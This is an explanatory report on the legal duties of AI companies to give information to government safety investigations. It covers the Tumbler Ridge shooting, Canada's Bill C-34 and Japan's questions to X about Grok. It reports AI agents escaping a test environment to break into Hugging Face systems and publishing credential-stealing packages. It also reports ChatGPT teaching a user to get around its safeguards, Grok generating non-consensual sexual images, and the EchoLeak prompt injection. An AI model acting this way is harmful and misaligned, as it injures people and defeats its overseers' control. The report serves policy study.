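# Duties of AI companies to give information to government safety investigations

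## What governments can ask of AI companies, and with what force

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) hold most of the facts about how their systems behave, such as safety test results and records of what users did. A government that wants to know whether an AI system is dangerous, or why one caused harm, usually has to get those facts from the company. Some laws now require companies to provide them. Elsewhere, officials can only ask, or use powers that legislators wrote with other industries in mind. Most of the duties specific to AI took effect in 2025 and 2026.

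The duties fall on developers and deployers. A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", trains an AI model or has one trained. A deployer uses a model in its own product or work, such as a bank that offers customers a chatbot built on another company's model. Many of the newer laws cover only developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Statutes usually define these models by the computing power used to train them.

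Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, for example by getting its help with a cyberattack, and it is the main argument for the duties. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting in ways that nobody directing it intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts deliberate harm under "malicious use", according to Inside Privacy, and loss of control under "malfunctions", according to IISD. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case, which the legal research institute LawAI recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, fits the definition of loss of control. An investigation of misuse leads to a user's account and its history, but an investigation of loss of control may lead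 to the developer's own test set-up, where there is no outside user to question.

### What an investigation tries to establish

After an incident, investigators try to reconstruct what the system did, why, and whose component contributed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical case in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A financial advisory firm deploys an assistant that runs on another company's model. The assistant can consult a store of documents and use a tool to make transactions. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, instructions an attacker inserted into text the assistant read, a model update, or a weak check on the transaction tool.

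The advisory firm can check its logs and replay events on the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can test whether the training data caused the problem. An outside regulator starts with only the system's visible behaviour, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for developers to disclose more. The regulator can therefore be the least confident of the three in its conclusions, and if it questions only one of the two companies, it may never learn the cause.

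Other investigations begin before any accident. Officials may want to check that a developer ran the tests it told the public about, or find out whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

### The evidence that companies hold

An investigator may need any of the following from a company:

- evaluation results, including those of tests that the developer never published;
- usage and monitoring logs, meaning users' prompts, the model's responses and actions, and the alerts from automated filters;
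- security records, such as who had access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and who tried to steal them;
- incident timelines: when the first alert came, who heard of it, what the company changed;
- staff knowledge, for instance an engineer's reasons for approving a release;
- the model itself, in the version that was running at the time.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows how little outsiders can work out without this material. An attacker could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway.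 They wrote that investigators would need activity logs, the model's reasoning traces (the text it generates while working through a task) and the change logs for Microsoft's defences to settle this.

Much of the evidence does not last. The text a model was working from when it made an error is lost unless someone saves it, and a developer can update a model without telling its customers, after which outsiders may be unable to reproduce the fault. Ezell and colleagues reported that, as of August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Automated monitors also miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues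 on generative AI cloud services, where people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Forms of duty, from the weakest to the strongest

| Form of duty | Who starts it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | The company, or an official who asks | No legal penalty, though perhaps bad publicity |
| Duty to cooperate without penalty | An official who asks | A breach of the law, but no fine |
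| Standing report | The company, at times the law sets | Usually a fine |
| Incident report | The company, after an event the law defines | Usually a fine, if officials learn of the event |
| Binding request for information | A regulator, in writing | A fine or a court order |
| Subpoena or compelled interview | An agency, a state attorney general or a legislative committee | Usually a court order, then punishment for contempt |
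| Inspection of premises | A regulator, sometimes without notice | A fine, or entry under a warrant |
| Compelled model access | A regulator, or experts it appoints | Usually a fine |

The order is only approximate, because a company can voluntarily open its model to government testers, and a short subpoena may burden it less than a long recurring report. Suppose a regulator asks a chatbot developer for six months of misuse logs, which record the conversations the company's filters flagged, the accounts behind them, and what the company did about each. Under the retention periods that Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic, the flagged conversations would still exist, but ordinary ones more than a month old would be gone. The regulator could therefore study the misuse the company caught but very little of what it missed.

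If sharing is voluntary, the developer can decline, send a summary, or share only a few cases in which its filters worked. US government testing of unreleased models is voluntary. The federal testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations since 2024 by the time it extended its agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it has no subpoena power. The Next Web pointed out that a company could legally withhold a dangerous model from the centre and release it anyway. The law also does not always allow a willing developer to share. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) notes that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, permits voluntary disclosure in emergencies, but a developer would struggle to justify handing over six months of old logs on that basis.

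Japan's AI law of 2025 requires developers to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for failing to do so. Under a law like that, a developer can still answer a request for information late or with little detail, and cite its users' privacy, and the regulator can do little except complain in public.

A standing report covers a subject the legislature has chosen in advance. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. LawAI objects that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company that examines its models less closely has less to report. The law does not require developers to report misuse logs.

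An incident report would tell the regulator more about what the logs contain, but only if something in the six months meets the legal definition of an incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act sets limits of two to 15 days for AI systems, depending on the harm. The developer first judges whether an event qualifies. OpenAI told EU officials about the Hugging Face breach, but it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. When an event does qualify, California requires only its date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The regulator in the example might receive a page about one account, while the company kept the rest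 of the log.

A binding request lets the regulator choose the questions. The developer can negotiate over dates and format, mark passages as trade secrets (information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect), or go to court. It faces a fine if it doesn't answer, and usually if it gives a misleading answer. But the regulator has to know whom to ask, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which officials need facts such as a model's capabilities and training compute to show that it falls under their authority, but cannot compel the developer to provide those facts until they have shown it. This matters a good deal for a model that a developer uses only in-house, though hardly at all for a public chatbot.

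A subpoena can compel testimony as well as documents. Investigators can put the employee who reviewed a flagged account under oath and ask why the account stayed open, which the log may not record. The developer can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the subpoena, but if it loses, it must comply or risk being held in contempt. Even then, investigators may not get all the material, since US authorities often need a warrant for the text of private messages, and the Constitution sets further limits.

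According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), authorities enforcing the AI Act can enter business premises unannounced, demand full access to documentation and datasets, and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. The developer could send lawyers to the inspection, but it could not choose which flagged conversations the officials read. Such powers are common in other industries. Drug makers must admit inspectors to their factories, and tax authorities can demand a firm's accounts. In those fields, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), governments had already settled what firms must do, and therefore what officials were entitled to see, but they are still working this out for AI.

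Model access would let investigators rerun the logged prompts and see whether the safeguards fail every time or failed once by chance. They would need the same version of the model, so the test is impossible if the developer has not kept it, whatever the law requires. The company's remaining choices mostly concern security, and Ezell and colleagues suggest testing on the company's premises or through a purpose-built connection.

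### Telling the public, the government or other companies

A company that has told the public about a danger may still have a duty to tell the government, and telling competitors is separate from both.

Developers usually inform the public through a system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish system cards from the private periodic reports that regulators receive under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. The code is a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Having both public and private reports is useful because a full account of how somebody got past a safeguard helps a regulator, but publishing it would also help the next attacker.

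Where no law requires publication, the company decides when to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cited a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. The EU code, which OpenAI had signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not clearly fit either category. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months.

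Governments may be limited in how they can share information they receive in confidence. California's officials can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The public gets aggregated information once a year. Officials cannot share the reports with other developers whose models have the same weakness, so LawAI recommends sending those developers confidential alerts.

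Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum says the agreement has led to concrete security improvements at member firms. It also warns governments against requiring companies to report information because they shared it with the group, since companies would then share less. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports.

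### Finding causes and finding fault

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says it investigates air crashes to determine their "probable causes" and recommend ways to prevent future ones. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the NTSB, writes the safety rules for airlines. A prosecutor or consumer protection agency investigates whether someone broke the law, and the inquiry can end in a fine or a lawsuit.

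Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine US industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation and recommends keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate. A proposal for Utah's AI office also follows the aviation model. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, companies in the state's testing programme would pledge to publish what investigators found. The EU has moved slightly in this direction, as its code of practice says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

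An inquiry into causes can still be compulsory. The transport board's statute lets it require witnesses and evidence "by subpoena or otherwise" (reproduced in FedLexGraph's *CHAPTER 11*). A similar board for AI could demand the six months of misuse logs solely to learn how the filters failed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar power that would let an agency obtain a developer's documents and access to its model after an incident. The same agency could then order the developer to change its security, so it would both investigate and order changes, two jobs that US aviation law separates.

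In the United States, AI companies now deal mostly with investigators who can punish or embarrass them. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) names the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees. It advises companies to carry out a "privileged" risk assessment before any subpoena arrives, meaning one that lawyers direct so that the company can try to keep it confidential. This is sensible for the company, but it may make the frankest internal account of what went wrong one of the hardest documents for an investigator to obtain.

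## The argument from misuse, and the account OpenAI banned before a shooting in Canada

The argument from misuse has five steps:

1. AI models can help people do serious harm.
2. The company that runs a model often sees signs of this before anyone else.
3. The company has reasons not to tell the authorities.
4. Governments therefore cannot rely on voluntary disclosure.
5. A legal duty to disclose is justified, as long as it is proportionate, meaning that what it achieves is worth what it costs, including the cost to users' privacy.

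In Canada, this became an argument about one case in February 2026, after a mass shooting by a young woman whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself.

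OpenAI's systems that scan for misuse had detected the suspect's account in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The company banned the account. It considered referring her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, but decided that her activity did not meet its threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Seek Your Sounds quoted that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

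Accounts differ on how contested the decision was. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's campaign page, says that some of the employees wanted to call the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, filed in a US federal court in September 2026. It alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that leaders including Altman overruled the team. Both the law firm and the province have an interest in showing that OpenAI was at fault.

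Van Rootselaar evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company then shared the account with the police.

OpenAI says it approached the RCMP "proactively" once it heard of the shooting. Seek Your Sounds also reported the provincial government's version, in which OpenAI's staff met provincial officials the day after the attack, at a previously arranged meeting, and did not mention the banned account. A day later the company asked the province for a contact at the RCMP. The public learned of the ban from the press about ten days after the shooting.

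Later, in September, an American journalist published some of her conversations with ChatGPT. They showed it teaching her how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. A second media report, in November, alleged that in the months before the attack ChatGPT had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and had joined in graphic violent fantasies, as summarised in Joveski (2026), *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*.

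### How much help the models gave

If the November allegations are correct, ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar practical help. The FBI says the rifle she used had a 3D-printed grip. It is much harder to tell whether she would have managed without the chatbot, because she had posted videos of herself firing guns and had other sources of advice. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he gave her advice and money and agreed to broadcast the attack.

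The model's role is clearer when its output is itself the harm. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) noted that in January 2026 people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent.

Political influence campaigns are weaker evidence of serious harm. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written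 comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention. Both campaigns combined AI with older methods, such as the front organisation and the false bylines.

### What the company sees, and what it misses

The evidence that companies see signs early is stronger, and it does not depend on the model having helped. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had revealed a wider set of covert operations by asking ChatGPT to edit status reports on them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar slip by accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the operators ran their platform accounts and kept them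 secure.

But a company that sees misuse early may see only a small part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that the people behind such campaigns typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different stages.

Signs of the Tumbler Ridge attack were also spread among different parties. Police had come to the house several times over Van Rootselaar's mental health. They had seized guns there and returned them when the lawful owner applied. She had posted pictures of firearms on a forum for violent videos, and the US prosecutors say she discussed the attack on the messaging service Discord from November 2025. OpenAI could have known little of this in June. The police knew about the guns and the mental health calls but not about her chats with ChatGPT. A referral from OpenAI might have led them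 to connect these facts, though nobody can say whether they would have acted on it.

This is a reason to give one investigator the power to question several companies. A rule that only requires each company to report what looks alarming on its own service would miss a plan spread across several services if it looks minor on each one.

### Why a company might keep quiet

OpenAI's stated reasons for its high threshold include concern for its users. It says it tries to avoid over-enforcement because police turning up at the door can distress a user, particularly, as Edelson quotes the company, a young person. A company that readily reported users would also lose the trust of people who tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else.

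A company may also have less creditable reasons to stay silent. Once it tells the police that it had concerns about a killer, the victims' families can ask why it did not speak up sooner. Families and the province have since filed more than thirty lawsuits against OpenAI. No public evidence establishes that fear of liability explains the silence at the meeting on 11 February, but any company's lawyers would have seen the risk.

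OpenAI discloses a good deal about misuse without being legally required to. Besides the reports of February, June and October, it published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, about accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. All of these reports describe operations that the company caught and stopped, so publishing them does its reputation some good. OpenAI had also caught the Tumbler Ridge account but then, in the eyes of many Canadians, mishandled it. Voluntary disclosure is likely to work worst in such cases, which are the ones investigators most need to hear about.

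Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, explained in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that every AI company sets its own policy on when to tell the police. Without figures for how many worrying accounts each company found, how many it referred and what happened with the rest, outsiders cannot tell from this one case whether OpenAI's decision in June 2025 was a rare error or the normal result of its rules. That is a much stronger reason to make companies report the figures than to make them report every worrying user.

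### What Canada's ministers demanded, and what followed

Federal ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February 2026. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said officials had expressed "disappointment" and that the government had not ruled out any option for regulating chatbots, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. He also demanded details of the safety protocols of AI platforms operating in Canada, according to The Logic. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government might tighten the law if OpenAI did not change its protocols. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a single national threshold for when companies must report people plotting violence, according to 620 CKRM.

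Fraser also wanted to know what conversations were taking place that the police were "currently blind to", according to paNOW. He was asking for general information about what happens on these services so that the government could decide what rules it needed, whereas Eby's threshold would produce a tip about a particular person in time for the police to intervene.

OpenAI announced "immediate steps" on 26 February. It later told the government that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, according to arcanistzed's blog post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. Altman apologised to the town in April, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The new criteria are OpenAI's own policy, so the company can change them again, and they do not bind its competitors.

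The government responded with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. Ministers had asked an expert panel whether to require companies to report imminent threats of violence, according to The Logic, but the bill does not require this. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had argued that mandatory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users. In *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), he welcomed the government's decision to require companies to be open about their reporting policies instead.

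Under the bill, if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to file and publish a "digital safety plan" that sets out the criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, along with the number of notifications and their circumstances. A new Digital Safety Commission could summon witnesses, take testimony under oath and demand documents. According to the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *The Safe Social Media Act* (2026), a report by an advocacy group that opposes the bill, the Commission's inspectors could require information from anyone who holds it, and neither they nor the Commission would need a warrant to use these powers. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe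 Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) gives the maximum administrative penalty as C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

If the bill had been law in June 2025, ChatGPT might have had to interrupt Van Rootselaar, although it is unclear whether describing violent scenarios counts as expressing an intention. OpenAI would still have been free not to call the police, and the company's plan might not have included her case. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reproduces the social media version of the clause, which requires figures on the notifications a company makes but not on the cases it considers and decides not to report. Regulations could also require the number of those cases, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether a company's threshold for reporting is too high.

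The Commission's powers would have made more difference after the shooting than before it. Within days, it could have asked OpenAI for the chats, the record of the staff debate and the names of those who took part. Instead, the police gathered evidence for their own inquiry while the public depended on leaks, journalists and court filings.

None of this is in force. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December 2026, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). A later statutory review would recommend whether to add a duty to notify the police. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked for a separate change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Ten months after the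 shooting, AI companies in Canada had no new legal duty to disclose information.

### False alarms and users' privacy

The main objection to a duty to report users is that most of the people reported would be innocent, because serious violence is so rare. Some made-up but reasonable numbers illustrate this.

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is planning serious violence. Suppose the company's filter catches 90% of these planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners and miss 100, but it would also flag about 100,000 other users, so only about one flagged user in 112 would be a real planner. If the company passed every flag to the police, they would investigate more than a hundred innocent people for each planner. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in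 1.1 million of the other users.

The ratio would be the same in a single country. If 10 million of those users lived in Canada, the police there would receive nine correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. The police could probably handle that many, but officers would read about 1,000 people's private conversations or visit their homes because of a bad joke or a novel they were writing.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms adds that a company cannot reliably find dangerous conversations without scanning all of them, and that people who know this will avoid sensitive subjects. It also fears that the police would receive messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court held that the sender of a text message can reasonably expect privacy even when the message is on someone else's phone.

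The point about scanning is partly out of date, because OpenAI was already scanning for misuse in 2025 with no law requiring it. A reporting duty would still make things worse for users if it penalized companies for missed threats but never for false reports. Companies would then set their filters to flag more people and keep more of their conversations.

Three common replies are that companies could use a higher threshold, have people review what the filter flags, or report patterns instead of individuals. The table shows estimates for the first two, using the same 1 billion users. The estimates for a higher threshold assume that the stricter filter catches half of the planners and wrongly flags one in a million other users. Those for human review assume that staff check the original filter's flags, dismissing 99% of the false ones and keeping 80% of the true ones.

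| Method | Planners reported | Planners missed | Innocent users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter filter | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| Original filter and human review | 720 | 280 | about 1,000 | 42% |

A higher threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 400 more planners. OpenAI's requirement of an "imminent and credible" risk was such a threshold, and Van Rootselaar's account fell below it. Anyone who thinks OpenAI should have reported her has to accept a lower threshold, and with it more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. Laidlaw, who thinks a narrowly drafted duty is possible, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

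Human review does better in this example and is affordable. At ten minutes a case, about nine people could review 100,900 flags in a year. But the company's staff would read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent users, and the result would depend on how well they judged the cases. A dozen people reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and reportedly could not agree.

Reporting patterns rather than individual users avoids the problem of false alarms, since no user's name leaves the company. Bill C-34 takes this approach and bars personal information from the safety plans. A regulator would learn a company's threshold and how often users cross it, and could press the company to change the threshold, but could not stop any particular attack this way. Geist accepts that limit for now, arguing that the government can see whether transparency is enough before it goes further.

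The calculation is a much weaker objection to an investigation that starts after an attack. The police had named Van Rootselaar, and a request for her two accounts would have exposed nobody else's chats, except for anything she had pasted in. A broad request, such as the one for six months of misuse logs in the earlier example, would produce almost entirely innocent people's conversations if the filter performed like the one here. An investigator who wants to know how well the filter works could take a random sample with the names removed, and ask for identities only where the sample contains a real threat. Removing names would give people only limited protection, because they often identify themselves in what they write.

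The argument from misuse gives good support to a duty to answer an investigator's questions about a known incident and a duty to report thresholds and totals. The case for a duty to report individual users before they have done anything is weaker, and it depends on error rates that companies have not published.

### Whether the argument covers loss of control

The argument from misuse begins with a person who wants to do damage and leaves evidence of that in a conversation. To apply to loss of control, it must instead begin with the premise that models can do serious harm on their own initiative. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 support that premise, though the agents were being tested and the damage was limited.

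The company is also less sure to be the first to notice when its own model misbehaves. A misuse filter checks for things that users typically say. To catch a misbehaving model, a developer has to record what the model does and look for behaviour it may not have anticipated, and a capable model may hide what it is doing. The owner of a system that the model has broken into may notice before the developer does. A duty to report what the company finds would then achieve little unless the company also had a duty to look for such behaviour.

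The other steps of the argument become stronger when the danger is a model out of control. A company has more reason to keep quiet about that than about a dangerous user, because it would be reporting its own failure, possibly in a product it is about to sell. The privacy objection mostly disappears when the incident happens in the developer's own tests, because the logs contain no customer's conversations. Disclosure would then mainly risk exposing commercial secrets and details of the company's security.

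## Japan's questions to X about Grok

In January 2026 Japan's government asked X, Elon Musk's social network, how it would stop people from using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Musk's company xAI develops Grok, and X deploys it by letting users call on it in their posts. Japan already had its 2025 AI law, which includes a duty to cooperate but no penalties. Canada had no AI law when its ministers confronted OpenAI in February.

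### What the AI Promotion Act asks of companies

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a "fundamental law", a kind of Japanese statute that sets basic policy and leaves the details to later legislation. Most of the Act aims to increase the development and use of AI in Japan. Three articles matter to an investigation, and the wording below comes from the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

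Article 16 requires the national government to "collect information" on how people develop and use AI, and to "analyze cases" in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed citizens' rights and interests. The government must then give "guidance" and "advice" or take "other necessary measures". Article 16 does not give officials the power to demand documents, and by itself it imposes no obligations on companies.

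Article 7 sets out the duties of anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business. These businesses are "to endeavor" to become more efficient by using AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The Act deliberately uses weaker wording for research institutes and ordinary citizens, who need only "endeavor" to cooperate. But it does not define cooperation, set a deadline for answering questions, list the documents businesses must provide, or prohibit misleading replies.

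Under Article 25(2), the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, "may ask for necessary cooperation" from anyone outside government if it finds this "particularly necessary". The Act mentions submitting materials and giving explanations among the things public bodies may be asked to do, but it has no such list for companies. Article 25(2) only lets the Headquarters ask, so any obligation to comply would have to come from Article 7.

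The Act contains no penalties, whereas South Korea's AI law gives officials a binding power to investigate. The Act also does not distinguish Japanese companies from foreign ones, and White & Case note that the government's guidelines of December 2025 expressly include overseas businesses. X therefore had a duty to cooperate, but the government could not enforce it.

The Cabinet Office, which runs the government's AI policy, had already tried out Article 16 in 2025. *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について* describes two studies. In the first, officials examined about 50 web apps known for making sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could, because cloud companies had cut off the others for breaking their terms. The officials could not work out how far the images had spread, since most circulate in closed groups. In the second, on AI in hiring, they interviewed several developers and employers, who described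 the care they took over fairness. Officials suspected that some newer products were made with less care. Both studies relied on what officials could see from outside and on companies that were willing to talk.

### The inquiry of January 2026

In the last days of 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the women. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18. In Japan, one user asked Grok to put Princess Kako in a "tiny bikini", using a photograph from the imperial family's New Year gathering, according to Must Share News' *Viral Grok lewding trend causes outrage in Japan*.

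X first blamed users for the illegal content made with Grok. On 3 January it warned that people who prompted Grok to make such content could lose their accounts, but it announced no change to Grok itself, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Tokyo Weekender's *X Corp Japan Warns Against Using Grok To Make Illegal Content* reports that X's Japanese subsidiary gave a similar warning and promised to work with the police.

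By 9 January only paying subscribers could make images with Grok on X, though anyone could still do so in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January xAI said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a restriction that also applied to subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

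On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for economic security and AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements and the company had not responded, as reported by Kaneko in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*. Officials had also sent written questions about what X was doing to prevent deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their own likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Onoda was not satisfied with xAI's new block. She said that if matters did not improve, the government would "promptly examine all possible options, including legal measures", and that it might act in the same way against other platforms.

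She did not say which law she meant. The AI Promotion Act has no penalties, so she must have meant another statute or a new one. Invezz reported that the Cabinet Office was trying to coordinate its next steps with the Justice Ministry, the police and the communications ministry.

Onoda's published remarks do not include the date the questions were sent, so X may have been silent for only a few days. The Cabinet Office does not appear to have published a reply from X or any findings, although X may have answered privately. Months later, WIRED found explicit AI-generated images of famous women still on Grok, and xAI took down the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

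Even a prompt reply might have revealed little, because the questions, as reported, were about safeguards, and a company can answer those by copying out its policies. X did something like this in April 2025, when it filled in a questionnaire from the communications ministry, *SNS等における違法情報等への対応に関するヒアリングシート* (2025). When the ministry asked how widely posts recruiting people for criminal jobs were circulating, X wrote that it had no specific data. To judge the Grok case, investigators would need to know how many such images Grok had made of people in Japan, how many requests it had refused, and when staff first noticed the trend.

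### Whether a duty without penalties is worth having

Authorities with stronger powers acted about as quickly as Japan's Cabinet Office. This weakens one argument for such a duty, that officials who cannot punish anyone can ask questions sooner because they do not need to build a legal case first. The Cabinet Office began its first Article 16 studies before the AI Strategic Headquarters existed, and it had written to X within about two weeks of the Princess Kako image. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026). The European Commission did not open its inquiry until 26 January, according to *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit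 images made by Grok* (Rankin, 2026).

Companies may also be franker when they do not expect a fine, as Wei and Heim concluded about incident reporting in other industries. The interviews on hiring are consistent with this, though those companies had little wrongdoing to admit. For X, the lack of penalties in Japan was less reassuring, because anything it admitted to the Cabinet Office might have reached investigators in Britain or California.

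The interests of small developers are a better argument against penalties. Article 7 applies to two-person start-ups as well as to Google, and its duty to cooperate is so vague that, if breaking it could lead to a fine, a start-up might need a lawyer to find out what the duty required. At a government meeting on the law in October 2026, one participant warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule covered them, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). This is a good reason not to attach penalties to Article 7 as it stands, but it does not rule out a narrower duty, with penalties, for the developers of the most capable models.

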